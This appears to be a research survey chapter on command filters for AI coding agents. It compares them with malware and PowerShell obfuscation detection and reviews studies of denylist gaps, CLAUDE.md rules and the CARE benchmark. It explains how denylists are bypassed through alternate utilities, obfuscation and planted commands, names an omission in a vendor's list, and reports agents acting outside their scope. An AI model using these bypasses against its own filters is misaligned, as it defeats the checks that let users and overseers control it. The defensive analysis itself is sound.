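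In *Defeating Opaque Predicates Statically through Machine Learning and Binary Analysis*, Tofighi-Shirazi, Asăvoae and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to identify opaque predicates by guessing from examples. Opaque predicates are conditions in a program that look as if they could be true or false but always come out the same way. The examples came from programs that the researchers had disguised with available tools, and the classifiers were up to 98 percent accurate without running the programs. The researchers also note that the same few constructions recur in disguised software. This makes the practical problem easier than the theoretical one, at least until somebody invents a construction that the classifier hasn't seen.

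### Running the program and watching it

Moser and colleagues concluded that static analysis needs to be supplemented with dynamic analysis, in which the analyst runs the program in a safe place and observes what it does. A program has to calculate its hidden constants when it runs, and most disguises then stop working.

Dynamic analysis can also miss harmful behavior, because each run follows only one path through the program. Tofighi-Shirazi and colleagues point out that some malware stays harmless until it receives a signal, for instance from a server that the malware's author controls. An analyst who doesn't send the signal won't see the harmful behavior.

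Many programs never finish on their own, so the analyst has to stop watching at some point. *Analyzing Memory Accesses in Obfuscated x86 Executables* (2005) notes that a virus can waste time until then.

A program can also check for signs that it is being analyzed, such as a debugger or features typical of a simulated computer, and do nothing harmful if it finds them. Unlike a slow program, it can then pass a test of any length. The analyst can make the simulation more realistic, but the malware author can then have the program check for subtler signs.

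Even tracking data while a program runs becomes unreliable when the program is designed to evade the tracking. Taint tracking marks data from a certain source, such as a password file, and follows the marks as the program copies and combines the data. In *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment*, Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar (2008) found that the technique is quite robust when it protects well-meaning software against attacks, but runs into many difficulties when the software itself may be malicious. Malware can be written so that the data loses its marks.

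Antivirus products in 2026 still use signatures, but they combine them with emulation, classifiers trained on large collections of files, and monitoring of running programs. They often also consult the vendor's servers about unfamiliar files. Each method catches some of what the others miss. It is hard to say how much a malware author who knows the whole combination could still get past it, because researchers seldom measure this. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser et al., 2024) reviewed 571 papers on disguising software and on defeating such disguises, most of them from 2016 to 2022. Only seven, or 1.2 percent, presented a new technique and also tested it against countermeasures that the other side might adopt. Published success rates in this field, for both attack and defense, were therefore mostly measured against opponents who had not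 yet adapted.

### How far the comparison with command filters goes

In both fields, the basic weakness is that a pattern matches one way of writing something when other ways exist. Lazarek and colleagues' experiment with rewritten shell scripts and ShellCheck nearly repeats the 2003 test on viruses. Malicious scripts and command lines have their own research literature and are even closer to what agents write.

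The miss rates of 5 to 100 percent all come from malware that somebody altered on purpose, and the scanners had recognized all the originals. An agent that makes an honest mistake writes the command in the usual way, so its command corresponds to an original. The rates are therefore relevant to planted commands, and perhaps to an agent determined to get past a refusal, but they don't estimate how often a denylist fails to catch an accident. Cavallaro and colleagues' contrast between well-meaning and malicious software applies here too.

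Malware authors can also install a scanner on their own computer and alter a program until the scanner no longer flags it. The scanner's maker may never learn of the failed attempts. Someone who uses prompt injection, by planting a command in a web page, can do the same with a copy of the agent product. The comparison is weaker for the agent itself, because its failed attempts go through the filter on the user's machine, where the harness can record them, count them and stop the session. This protects less if the agent can read the list of patterns, as it often can when the list is in the project folder.

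The most important difference is that a command filter can refuse a command it can't classify. A scanner based on the 2005 detector has to let a program run when the detector returns "don't know", because people install all sorts of software and much of it is too complicated to analyze. An agent can rewrite a refused command more plainly in seconds, while a software company can't rewrite its product to suit every scanner. Software companies also have legitimate reasons to disguise their programs, but an agent usually has no such reason to disguise a command.

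How useful this advantage is depends on how much the filter can analyze. A filter that refused all embedded code would have interrupted most of the runs in the collection of Python projects described earlier, even though those runs involved no disguise.

In other respects a command filter has a harder job than a malware scanner. A virus is malicious on every computer, so an analyst can study a sample for days and then send a signature to millions of machines. De Sutter and colleagues accordingly describe the aim of disguising malware as delaying detection until the malware has earned enough money or done enough damage. A command that deletes files may be right in one folder and wrong in another, so no laboratory can classify it in advance. The filter has to classify the command before it runs, because correcting a mistake the next day doesn't restore the files.

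Testing a command in a copy of the system first would be the counterpart of dynamic analysis and would have the same blind spots. The copy may lack the file or network connection that makes the command harmful, or the command may become harmful only later. A sandbox around the real run doesn't depend on predicting what the command will do.

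## Detecting malicious scripts and command lines

Security software for Windows has checked shell code for more than a decade. Like an agent's command filter, it has to judge code that may be harmless, malicious or disguised. PowerShell, which Microsoft first released in 2006, is a Windows shell with its own scripting language. Administrators use it to configure computers and automate tasks, and attackers use it because it comes with Windows and can access most of the system.

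### Why keyword rules failed

Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* describes how signatures for PowerShell lost ground. Suppose a script prints a certain word and a signature searches for that word. The script's author can split the word into pieces:

```
Write-Output ('hel' + 'lo')
```

This prints `hello`, but a search for `hello` doesn't match it. Scanner makers responded by joining such pieces before matching. Malware authors switched to Base64, and scanner makers added decoding for that too. Malware authors then used simple ciphers, which most scanners could not undo. AgentTrust's rewrites of shell commands have the same weakness.

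Scanner makers then wrote signatures for the disguises themselves. According to Microsoft, these make up the vast majority of signatures for malicious scripts. They fail when the disguise looks like normal programming. Microsoft gives the example of a short script that downloads a web page and runs code from it. Legitimate scripts do this too, so a signature for it would produce too many false positives.

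Google's security staff had similar trouble with rules for logged command lines. The main example in *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider type commands on someone else's computer. An engineer compares a false alarm with a real attack and changes the rule to require a short string of symbols that occurs only in the attack. This removes the false alarm, but the rule then misses attacks that set up the connection in another way. Even a well-tuned rule goes out of date as the company's systems change.

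### Scanning code as the interpreter receives it

Like an encrypted virus, a disguised script must eventually turn into code that can run. Microsoft used this fact in the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI), which it announced in 2015 for Windows 10. Just before PowerShell runs a piece of code, it passes the code to the installed security product. text/plain's *Defensive Technology* (2024) explains that the product then returns a verdict of "allow" or "deny".

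If a script decodes some text and has PowerShell run the result, the scanner receives the decoded code too, so it doesn't need to handle the encoding itself. AMSI also gives the scanner the contents of script files, which a log of command lines doesn't include when the command line only names the file to run.

Hendler, Kels and Rubin (2019), in *AMSI-Based Detection of Malicious PowerShell Code Using Contextual Embeddings*, compared command-line logging with AMSI over one week in a large organization. Command-line logging recorded about 177 million PowerShell events, and AMSI recorded about 374 million, because one command can lead to several pieces of code. More than 8 percent of the AMSI events contained at least 16,000 characters of code, compared with fewer than 0.0008 percent of the logged command lines. The word `function`, which begins a function definition, was 277 times as common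 in the AMSI events. A filter that checks only command lines therefore misses much of the code that PowerShell runs.

AMSI doesn't remove every disguise. The `Write-Output` line above reaches the scanner with its two pieces still separate, because PowerShell joins them only while running the line. AMSI also scans generated code only after the code that generated it has run, so the earlier code may already have changed something. Malicious code can also try to turn the scanning off. Hendler and colleagues found such attempts in their data, though scanners can look for them as a sign of malice.

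AMSI is also limited to interpreters that call it. PowerShell, Windows' older script hosts and Office macros do, but Microsoft states that AMSI doesn't currently support Python or Perl. It would therefore miss the inline Python that many coding agents write, even on Windows.

For Office macros, the interface lets the scanner examine behavior as well as code. Office records a macro's calls to the operating system as it runs. When the macro makes a call that Microsoft considers high-risk, Office pauses it and sends the record to the scanner. The scanner can then check what the macro has done, including the values it used, and stop it before the risky call executes.

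AMSI supplies the code, but the security product still has to classify it. Hendler and colleagues trained a neural network for this, first on a large collection of unlabeled public scripts to learn how words are used in PowerShell, then on code labeled as malicious or harmless. On code from a later period, it detected nearly 90 percent of the malicious samples with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Applied to all 374 million events in the week above, that rate would produce about 374,000 false alarms, though fewer distinct ones if the same harmless code ran many times.

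A year earlier, in *Detecting Malicious PowerShell Commands using Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the same three researchers were more pessimistic about prevention. They considered it generally impractical to block malicious commands before execution, because PowerShell can run commands from memory. They intended their detector to raise alerts for people to investigate. An agent's harness can block a command before it runs, but not the code that a permitted command then loads.

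### Disguise as a warning sign

A defender who can't reverse a script's obfuscation may still be able to detect that the script is obfuscated. *Revoke-Obfuscation* (Bohannon and Holmes, 2017) describes a detector for PowerShell built on this idea.

Their tool uses PowerShell's own parser to turn a script into a syntax tree, which shows which parts are commands, variables, strings and so on. It then computes statistics from the tree. Counting characters separately for each kind of part is useful because a character that is normal in a string may be very unusual in a variable's name. A method called logistic regression combines the statistics into a probability that the script is disguised:

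*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ))

Each *x* is one statistic, and each *w* is a weight learned from scripts already labeled as disguised or not. The constant *b* sets the starting point. A statistic with a large positive weight pushes the probability toward 1. The method uses no signatures for particular disguises, so it can detect a new one that distorts the statistics in the same way as those in the labeled scripts.

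Bohannon and Holmes also published a large collection of PowerShell scripts, which Hendler and colleagues used for their neural network. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) used Bohannon and Holmes's detector to find disguised code in a set of malware samples. The detector identified some sophisticated patterns that another tool, which removes disguises by running scripts in a sandbox, had failed to resolve.

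A detector of this kind has a narrower task than a command filter. Disguised scripts can be harmless, and a script that deletes every file can be written plainly. The script in Microsoft's example, which downloads and runs code, is dangerous or useful depending on the code it downloads.

Outrata, Polak and Kopp (2024), working at Cisco, considered Revoke-Obfuscation powerful but too slow for large deployments because it builds a syntax tree for each script. The small language model in their paper, *Command-line Obfuscation Detection using Small Language Models*, reads only the text of a command line and covers five Windows programs, including PowerShell.

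In laboratory tests, the model wrongly flagged about 5 of 130,045 ordinary commands and missed about 11 of 12,846 disguised ones, based on its published rates. The researchers then ran it on 24 million new commands from about 1,000 organizations and checked by hand what it flagged. They trained it further on these corrections so it would ignore harmless disguises, and tested it on four more days of commands.

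| What the flagged commands were | Three days, before retraining | Four days, after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| disguised and malicious | 38 | 64 |
| disguised and harmless | 148 | 6 |
| not disguised | 583 | 21 |

Only 5 percent of the alarms in the first test concerned malicious commands. The share was low because disguised commands are rare in real use, not because the model had become worse. About 1 command in 11 was disguised in the laboratory, while the researchers estimated the real share at about 1 in 300,000. A false positive rate of 5 in 130,045 produces about 920 false alarms in 24 million commands, far more than the number of malicious commands among them. After retraining, 70 percent of the alarms were correct. Nobody checked the millions of commands that the model didn't flag, so its miss rate in real use is unknown.

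Of the 186 disguised commands in the first test, 148 (about 80 percent) were harmless. Some contained unnecessary escape characters or built their text from variables. Disguise is therefore a reason to examine a command more closely, but it doesn't prove an attack.

Language models can also examine scripts more closely, but they miss things too. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark in which models extract traces of an attack from malicious scripts, cites an earlier evaluation on PowerShell scripts from a single malware campaign. The best model in that evaluation reached 69.6 percent accuracy for full web addresses and 88.8 percent for domain names. An LLM judge may have similar difficulty working out where a disguised command connects.

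### Classifiers trained on command lines

Cloud companies had command filters before coding agents existed, because their own staff can cause an outage with one wrong command. *Command-line Risk Classification using Transformer-based Neural Architectures* (Notaro, Haeri and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system at Huawei. Staff connect to production machines through an intermediate computer that intercepts every command, compares it with lists of rules, and forwards or blocks it.

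When a command matches no rule, blocking it can delay urgent repairs during an outage, and allowing it can let a dangerous command through. The researchers therefore trained a language model on 71,164 public shell scripts, and then on commands from the company's production systems. Experts had checked the labels, which classified these commands as safe, risky or never allowed.

The model detected 91.6 percent of the commands in the two dangerous classes, and 97.2 percent of its alarms were correct. Since about 20 percent of the commands were dangerous, these figures imply a false positive rate of roughly 0.7 percent. The model detected 87.5 percent of the commands that should never run, with no false alarms, but these commands made up only 0.3 percent of the data, so the 87.5 percent is based on perhaps a dozen examples.

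The researchers estimated that Huawei's staff ran about 3 million commands a month. At that volume, a detection rate of 91.6 percent would still miss about 50,000 dangerous commands. The classifier still helped improve the rules. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of the existing system and had experts examine only the disagreements, which uncovered several risky commands that the rules had missed.

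Momeni and colleagues at Google combined the two methods. A deliberately loose set of patterns selects anything that could be an attack, and a small classifier then removes most of the false alarms. For reverse shells, the patterns cut about 250 billion logged events a day to 70,000, and the classifier cuts those to about 5. After the system removes duplicates, analysts receive roughly one case every two days.

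The researchers also used a year of command lines to test whether the analysts' feedback helped. A classifier trained only once found 43 attacks and raised 107 false alarms. One retrained daily on the analysts' verdicts found the same 43 attacks and 10 more, and raised 30 false alarms. A classifier that counts short sequences of words did as well as language models built to capture meaning. Text patterns can therefore be useful when a classifier weighs many of them together and people keep correcting it.

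Google's system reports commands for investigation after they have run, so it can report only the most suspicious ones. Its threshold depends partly on how many cases the analysts can handle each day. A command filter has to decide on every command before it runs.

Published accuracy figures for such classifiers can be very misleading. *SENTINEL* (Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested several ordinary classifiers on a collection of Windows commands with about 15 harmless ones for each malicious one. Labeling every command harmless would be about 94 percent accurate on this collection, and several of the classifiers scored above 98 percent. The paper also tested the classifiers on 50 commands from Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against American infrastructure, and 50 harmless commands that used the same programs. Two classifiers that had scored 98.7 and 99.3 percent on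 the first collection detected only 50 and 58 percent of the attack commands.

SENTINEL, the researchers' own system, examines single characters, words and the preceding commands. It detected 94 percent of the Volt Typhoon commands, about a quarter of which resembled commands in the training data, but it flagged 10 percent of the harmless ones. On the larger collection, it detected 81.8 percent of malicious commands at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. That rate represents a single false alarm among only about 1,000 harmless commands, so it could change a good deal with more data.

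### Living off the land

Volt Typhoon's operators mostly used programs already on the computers they broke into. Security researchers call this "living off the land". A malware scanner has no new program file to examine, and administrators need the programs the operators used.

Two public catalogs list programs that attackers can use in this way. GTFOBins covers Unix programs that can bypass local security restrictions on badly configured systems. *Living Off The Land Binaries and Scripts (and now also Libraries)* (LOLBAS) covers programs, scripts and libraries signed by Microsoft. Its entries must generally have an "unexpected" function, because the project does not aim to document intended uses. The catalogs can help filter authors find permitted programs that start other programs, but volunteers can list only the functions that somebody has noticed.

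Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues (2021) measured in *Survivalism* how often malware uses existing system programs for malicious purposes. They collected 31.8 million samples of Windows programs, mostly malware, and obtained records of what about 16 million of them did when run. On average, 9.4 percent of the samples in the collections of ordinary malware used system programs this way. The share was 26.3 percent for malware from advanced groups, many of them working for governments. In a collection of harmless software, 2.1 percent of the samples used system programs in the same ways.

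These figures for malware are probably too low, because some malware does nothing when it detects a test environment. The study also left out attackers who type commands themselves. The Hacker News (2025) reported a much higher figure from the security company Bitdefender, which analyzed 700,000 incidents and found living off the land in 84 percent of major attacks. Bitdefender sells a product against the practice. Its figure doesn't contradict the study's, because it counted attacks, which can involve many steps, instead of individual malware samples.

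When Barr-Smith and colleagues measured how malware uses programs, less than 2 percent of the uses involved an unexpected function of the kind LOLBAS documents. In the rest, the malware used a program for its normal purpose, such as changing a setting or listing the computer's users. A denylist of unusual functions would have missed nearly all of this activity, and blocking the normal functions too would stop administrators from doing their work.

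Antivirus products also had trouble with this. The researchers ran a reverse shell through six Windows programs on computers protected by ten popular products. The products detected 4 of the 60 combinations. Nine months after the researchers told the makers, the products detected 25. The researchers then changed the code the Windows programs delivered but kept the programs' arguments the same, and 19 of the 25 worked again. Many of the new rules had evidently matched the sample rather than the technique. Some makers replied that rules for the technique would cause too many false positives.

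Malware used system programs in these ways about 4.6 times as often as harmless software did, so such use is some evidence that a program is malicious. But if 1 program in 1,000 on a company's computers were malware and every such use raised an alarm, only about 1 alarm in 220 would be correct.

Disguising a command changes its text in ways that statistical methods can detect. But when an attacker uses an ordinary tool in the ordinary way, the command may be identical to one that an administrator typed the day before.

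A classifier can then tell them apart only with other information, such as who ran the command, what came before it and where the data went. SENTINEL uses some of this by examining up to five commands from the same hour together. Listing users is routine, but it may be suspicious after several other searches for accounts and passwords. This part of the system added only 2 percentage points of accuracy on the Volt Typhoon commands, perhaps because it was trained on just 355 malicious sequences. It also can't connect steps that are days apart, as Volt Typhoon's often were.

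## A survey of 1,709 denylists written for coding agents

Google and Huawei employ specialists to maintain their command-line rules. A coding agent's denylist is usually a few lines in a project's settings file. Teams can keep such settings under version control to share them, as Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains, so many lists are public on GitHub. Chen and Lin collected 1,709 of them with 13,332 rules, or about eight rules per list. They then measured how often a list that blocks one way of doing something leaves another way open. (The current version of their paper is called *CMDNeedle*, after the tool they built for this.)

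### What it means to block an operation

One list in the survey is meant to protect files with `.env` in their names, because these files often hold passwords. It has six rules, each for a common program that displays or searches text. The rule `cat *.env*`, for example, matches any `cat` command that mentions such a file, because `*` stands for any text. Chen and Lin found other standard programs that print the same file and match none of the six rules.

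To call this a failure, one first has to say what the list was supposed to block. As described earlier, Chen and Lin treat a rule as a test on a command *c* with arguments *a*, and an operation *o* as a change of state. A denylist *L* blocks a command if any of its rules matches. Then

- *L* blocks *o* if it blocks at least one command that performs *o*;
- *L* fully blocks *o* if it blocks *o* and, for all *c* and *a*, (*c*, *a*) performs *o* ⇒ *L* blocks (*c*, *a*);
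- *L* incompletely blocks *o* if it blocks *o* and, for some *c* and *a*, (*c*, *a*) performs *o* and *L* does not block (*c*, *a*).

The paper's formula for "fully blocks" has an extra "not" before the last part. Read literally, it requires a list to block at least one command that performs the operation and also to block none, which is impossible. The text around the formula gives the meaning above.

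Suppose a denylist contains only the rule `mkdir *`. The rule matches `mkdir reports`, so the list blocks one way of creating the folder `reports`. The inline Python command from an earlier section creates the same folder but doesn't match the rule, so the list blocks the operation incompletely. Chen and Lin call such a command a bypass. A bypass doesn't require a software flaw, because the program can be working as documented.

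The definition excludes operations for which a list has no rule at all. For example, the `.env` list has no rule about the file `README`, presumably because nobody minds if the agent reads it, so the survey doesn't count that as a gap.

### How the survey worked

Chen and Lin found 24,453 repositories with denylists for Claude Code and took a random sample of 1,000. They added 573 lists for OpenCode and 136 for Codex, whose command rules were still new and experimental. They left out products that keep the list in the user's home folder, because those lists rarely reach GitHub. About 95 percent of the lists came from projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, and 11 came from projects with 1,000 or more.

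The survey covered seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing the owner. It excluded running code because that leaves no single trace in the file system, and moving a file because that amounts to copying and deleting it.

The test machine was a standard installation of Debian 13.5. For each program, a language model read the documentation and suggested ways to perform one of the seven operations with that program alone. The researchers' tool ran each suggestion in a sandbox and kept it only if the effect occurred. The whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model use, so both a team testing its own list and an attacker could afford it.

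The sandbox test was looser than the formal definition. It checked for the essential effect and ignored error messages and anything else the command did. This makes sense for secrets, because a program that prints a password has exposed it even if the program then fails.

Chen and Lin assumed that each product applies its rules without mistakes, and they excluded chains of commands. Their figures therefore measure only the variation that arises because different programs can have the same effect. They don't include the shell's own ways of rewriting a command.

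### How many lists had gaps

For each operation, Chen and Lin took the lists that block it in at least one form and calculated the share that block it incompletely. The share ranged from 69.0 to 98.6 percent across operations. A list with a single gap counts the same as a list with two hundred, so these figures do not mean that a typical list lets through 69 percent or more of dangerous commands.

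The failure rate was above 46 percent for every agent and above 44 percent at every level of project popularity. The most popular projects had the lowest failure rates on four of the seven operations, but that group had at most 11 lists, so a single list changes the rate by nine percentage points or more.

The survey also measured how many further commands a list with gaps would have to block to close an operation completely:

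| Operation | Fewest | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| reading a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| creating a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| writing to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| deleting a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| copying a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| changing the owner | 7 | 11 | 12 |
| changing permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |

These counts are the most direct evidence of how much the utilities on an ordinary Linux system overlap, and they differ enormously between operations. A developer could add three commands for changing permissions to a denylist in a minute. Listing the commands that read files is much harder, because a great many programs can display some of a file's contents.

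Some lists did block reading completely, since no operation had a failure rate of 100 percent. Every list that failed to block reading left at least 200 commands unblocked. The successful lists probably didn't name 200 programs individually. They more likely used a broad pattern, such as one that matches any command containing the protected file's name. Like the search for `end.txt` described earlier, such a pattern produces both false positives and false negatives.

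A list's author would have to add 180 commands on average, and up to 603, to fully block every operation that the list already blocks in part. The average is lower than the 217 for reading alone because many lists don't try to block reading.

The figure of 217 needs some caution, because elsewhere in the paper Chen and Lin count only 144 commands that can get past any list for any of the seven operations. The two numbers can't be counts of the same thing. The larger one may include several forms of one program as separate commands, which would make it a count of ways to read a file rather than of programs that can read one. Chen and Lin don't explain the difference.

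### Why the lists had gaps

Chen and Lin tested three possible causes statistically and considered two confirmed. The evidence for the causes is weaker than the evidence that the gaps exist.

Chen and Lin first asked whether denylist authors miss commands because they don't know about them. If so, obscure programs should get past lists more often than familiar ones. Using Debian's popularity statistics, they found this pattern for six operations, but popularity made almost no difference for deletion. However, they counted a program as a bypass if it got past even one list. With so many lists, nearly any program that can perform an operation will get past at least one, so the test may largely show which programs can perform the operation. An author may also know a program well and leave it out because agents rarely use it.

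Another possible cause is versatility. Authors may deliberately leave a program off a list because it has harmless uses that they want to keep. Programs that could perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for programs that could perform only one. In a randomly chosen pair with one program of each kind, the versatile program gets past more lists about 65 percent of the time, if ties count as half. That is a small effect by the scale the paper uses, and part of it arises because a program that can both read and delete files can get past lists that block reading as well as lists that block deletion. The comparison can't show whether anyone left a program out on purpose.

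Chen and Lin tested whether denylist authors overlook programs whose dangerous ability is hidden behind a different purpose. They used the TLDR pages, short community-written guides to each command's most common uses. Among programs whose guide mentions reading a file, 45.0 percent were bypasses for reading, compared with 15.3 percent of the others. Across all operations, the figures were 40.1 and 5.7 percent. They rejected that explanation and concluded that the missed commands are mostly ones whose abilities are plain from their guides.

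That conclusion doesn't follow from the percentages alone, because it also depends on the sizes of the two groups. If 100 programs had guides that mention reading and 900 had guides that don't, the first group would contain 45 bypasses and the second about 138. Most of the missed commands would then be ones whose guides don't mention reading. The percentages do show that an author who read the guides would find many of the gaps.

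### A gap in a vendor's own list

The built-in list mentioned earlier, which omits a utility that can start a shell, belongs to Claude Code's auto mode. It covers language interpreters, shells and the script runners of package managers. The list isn't public, so Chen and Lin reconstructed it by experiment. They reported the omission to Anthropic, which was still reviewing the report when they wrote.

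They describe the list as a denylist, but Anthropic explains that auto mode uses it only to set aside broad allow rules. The omission therefore matters only to users who have written a broad allow rule for the omitted utility, which lets that utility's commands skip the LLM judge. The interpreter rules that many users have written are mostly a different problem, because Anthropic's examples, Python and Node, are on the list.

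This gap is narrower than the ones in the GitHub lists, but the company that left it knows its product and has good reason to maintain the list.

### Objections to the failure rate

Counting one missed command as a failure is right for planted commands but too strict for accidents. A list that covers the few programs agents usually read files with would prevent most accidental reads but still fail in this survey. A better measure for accidents would weight each command by how often agents write it. Chen and Lin had no data on that frequency and ran no agents.

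The survey's larger weakness is that it infers what each denylist's author wanted to block from what the rules block. It justifies this inference by arguing that an author who wants to stop an operation will have blocked at least one command that performs it, and that authors keep their lists short because unnecessary rules get in the way of normal work.

The first argument is persuasive, but it shows only that the list probably blocks the operations its author cares about. The failure rate also assumes that the author cares about every operation the list blocks. An author who blocks a program that downloads files may only want to prevent network access. Because the program also creates files, the survey would treat file creation as something the author wants to block and count `touch` as a gap. The same happens with a rule against an interpreter, which Chen and Lin explicitly treat as an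 attempt to block several file operations. The short-list argument doesn't help here, since a single rule can block many operations that its author never considered.

Chen and Lin answer doubts about their method by saying that their results are lower bounds. The language model surely missed some commands, and they counted only commands whose effect the sandbox had confirmed, so a more thorough search could only find more gaps. They are right about the search, and their exclusion of chained commands strengthens the argument. But finding more commands that delete files doesn't make the result more accurate for a list whose author never wanted to prevent deletion. The true share of lists that fail at their purpose could therefore be lower than the published share. Chen and Lin acknowledge that interviewing the lists' authors would be the precise way to find out how much lower.

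The survey also omits network effects, because testing them would have required simulated servers. It therefore doesn't cover an agent sending a secret to another computer, which is often the actual damage. The results are specific to one machine. A developer's laptop with more software installed would offer more ways to read a file, and a stripped-down container would offer fewer.

How much a gap in the denylist matters depends on what other checks a command faces. Chen and Lin argue that the denylist provides most of the protection, but they assume that a person answers the prompts. In newer versions of Claude Code, sessions in the terminal and in VS Code start in auto mode unless the user has changed the setting, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In auto mode, the LLM judge usually checks commands that get past the denylist. Claude Code also has a mode that skips nearly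 all checks but still applies deny rules, according to Anthropic, so the denylist is often the only filter left. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25 percent of interactive sessions started in that mode.

A sandbox could also contain the commands that a denylist misses, but *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found no isolation paper that tests its own defense against an adversary who exploits gaps in a denylist. Rashidi also notes that the enforcement papers all assume an honest policy author and do not study mistakes in writing the policy.

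### Rules written in ordinary language

Many developers write their rules as sentences instead of patterns, in a file called `CLAUDE.md`, which Claude Code reads as instructions. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, asked how many of these sentences Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce without extra code. Those controls include deny rules, ask rules and sandbox settings.

The study collected 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files in August 2026. A program extracted 4,661 lines and sentences containing words such as "must" or "never", and a language model marked 870 of them as security rules. The model found a matching control for 144 of these, or 16.6 percent. It was instructed to count doubtful cases as matches, so two security practitioners independently labeled a sample of 180 extracts. Under the strict standard they settled on, 4.4 percent of the security rules had a match, with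 a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.6 to 6.7 percent. One practitioner's looser reading gave 14.3 percent.

To count as a match, a control had to cover the whole rule, including the action, its target, any condition and whose approval was needed. These are some of Yan's examples:

| Rule in the file | Match? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "do not run rails credentials" | yes | a deny rule can match this command |
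| "commit and push only when asked" | yes | an ask rule makes the agent request approval |
| "run npm publish only when cutting a release" | no | a pattern can't tell whether a release is under way |
| "never commit secrets or tokens" | no | the controls don't examine what a commit contains |

The rules without a match mostly depend on facts that the command's text doesn't contain, such as the contents of a file, the state of another system or the purpose of an action. Unlike a deny pattern, a sentence can name these semantic properties directly.

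The difference between a match and a near miss can be small. An ask rule for `npm publish` would let the user refuse whenever no release is due, much as the ask rule for commits does. The strict standard also rejects a control that works only by blocking many safe actions too, although a sound filter is allowed to do this. A team willing to publish every release by hand could deny `npm publish`, so the share of rules that a team could enforce if it accepted some inconvenience is higher than 4.4 percent.

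In another respect the figure is too generous, because a match means only that a suitable control exists. Yan didn't check whether the projects had switched the controls on or whether the controls worked. A deny rule for `rails credentials`, for example, stops that command, but if another program can display the same secrets, the rule has the kind of gap Chen and Lin measured.

The percentages also apply only to rules that the extraction program found. A practitioner read 50 of the files in full and identified 95 security rules, of which the program had found 63. The program tended to miss rules phrased as plain statements. On a second collection of `CLAUDE.md` files, the language model found matches for 25.1 percent of the rules. Nobody checked those matches by hand, and the model had reported far too many matches on the first collection.

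Additional code could turn some of the remaining rules into automatic checks, such as a scanner that searches commits for passwords. The language model put about half of the 870 rules in this category, though again no human confirmed its classification. For the rest, the developer relies on the agent to read and obey them.

Yan cites a result from Rashidi's review in which removing one such sentence, about the permitted scope of a task, raised the rate of actions outside that scope from 0 to 17.1 percent. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four agents the same 278-word rules file. On tasks where two of its rules clashed, three agents followed the task and one followed the rule. The experiment was also meant to test whether the file keeps agents from attempting forbidden web requests, but a script error left a separate gate blocking those requests in every run, including those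 without the file.

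## Benchmarks of command filters for agents

Chen and Lin's survey counts the denylists that have a gap, but not the share of dangerous commands that gets through. Researchers measure that share by running a filter on commands labeled dangerous or safe, then counting the dangerous ones it allows and the safe ones it blocks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CARE* for their own filter, also called CARE, and for several others.

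### How CARE reaches a verdict

CARE receives the command's text and a little context, such as the location of the project folder and the targets of symbolic links, but not the user's request.

It first canonicalizes the command in a single pass, without running anything. It removes outer shells that only start another command, simplifies quotation marks and undoes some encodings. It also keeps the original text, so later steps can match either version.

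CARE then parses the command and gives it four scores between 0 and 1:

- **Meaning** comes from a dictionary of about 250 program names, sorted into classes that range from reading files (0) to destroying data (1). Some options raise the score.
- **Path** depends on which files the command touches and how. Reading an ordinary system file scores 0.10 and writing to it 0.70, while any access to a stored key scores at least 0.85.
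- **Pattern** comes from 139 rules, most of them based on public catalogs of attack techniques. CARE multiplies each matching rule's confidence by a weight for its source and takes the highest result.
- **Structure** reflects risky constructions, such as passing one command's output to an interpreter.

CARE calculates a command's total score as 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure. It allows commands that score below 0.15, blocks those that score 0.35 or more, and treats those in between as unclear. For example, `mkdir reports` scores 0.15 for meaning and 0 for everything else, so its total is 0.045 and it runs. One of the paper's examples, which copies a project's files to another computer, scores 0.40 for meaning and 0.75 for pattern. Its total is 0.345, just below the threshold for blocking.

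CARE blocks an unclear command immediately if one piece of evidence is strong enough, such as a write to a protected path. Otherwise, an LLM judge receives the command, the total score and the rules that matched, and makes the decision. The judge is instructed to answer "dangerous" when in doubt.

CARE only partly fails closed. A program missing from the dictionary gets a meaning score of 0.35, which adds only 0.105 to the total, so CARE allows it unless other evidence counts against it. When parsing fails, CARE blocks the command outright only if it also contains a word associated with high risk.

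### The main test

The main test has 220 dangerous commands, mostly from two public collections of attack tests, and 329 safe ones, mostly from a collection that pairs shell commands with English descriptions. The general LLM judge in the table is an open model with 30 billion parameters. It received only the command and output a one-word answer, so it is a weak example by late 2026 standards. Granite Guardian is an IBM model for detecting unsafe text and wasn't designed for shell commands.

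| Filter | Dangerous commands detected | Safe commands blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 regular expressions | 17.27% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| General LLM judge | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17.25 ms |
| CARE without its judge | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |

The regular expressions never blocked a safe command, but they missed about five of every six dangerous ones. Granite Guardian detected the most dangerous commands but also blocked nearly half the safe ones. Only 23 of the 549 commands reached CARE's judge, which released three of them, all harmless. The difference between the last two rows comes entirely from those three commands and could be due to chance.

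CARE's result also depends on its lower threshold. Moving it from 0.15 to 0.10 raises detection to 96.82 percent, but CARE then blocks 23.10 percent of the safe commands.

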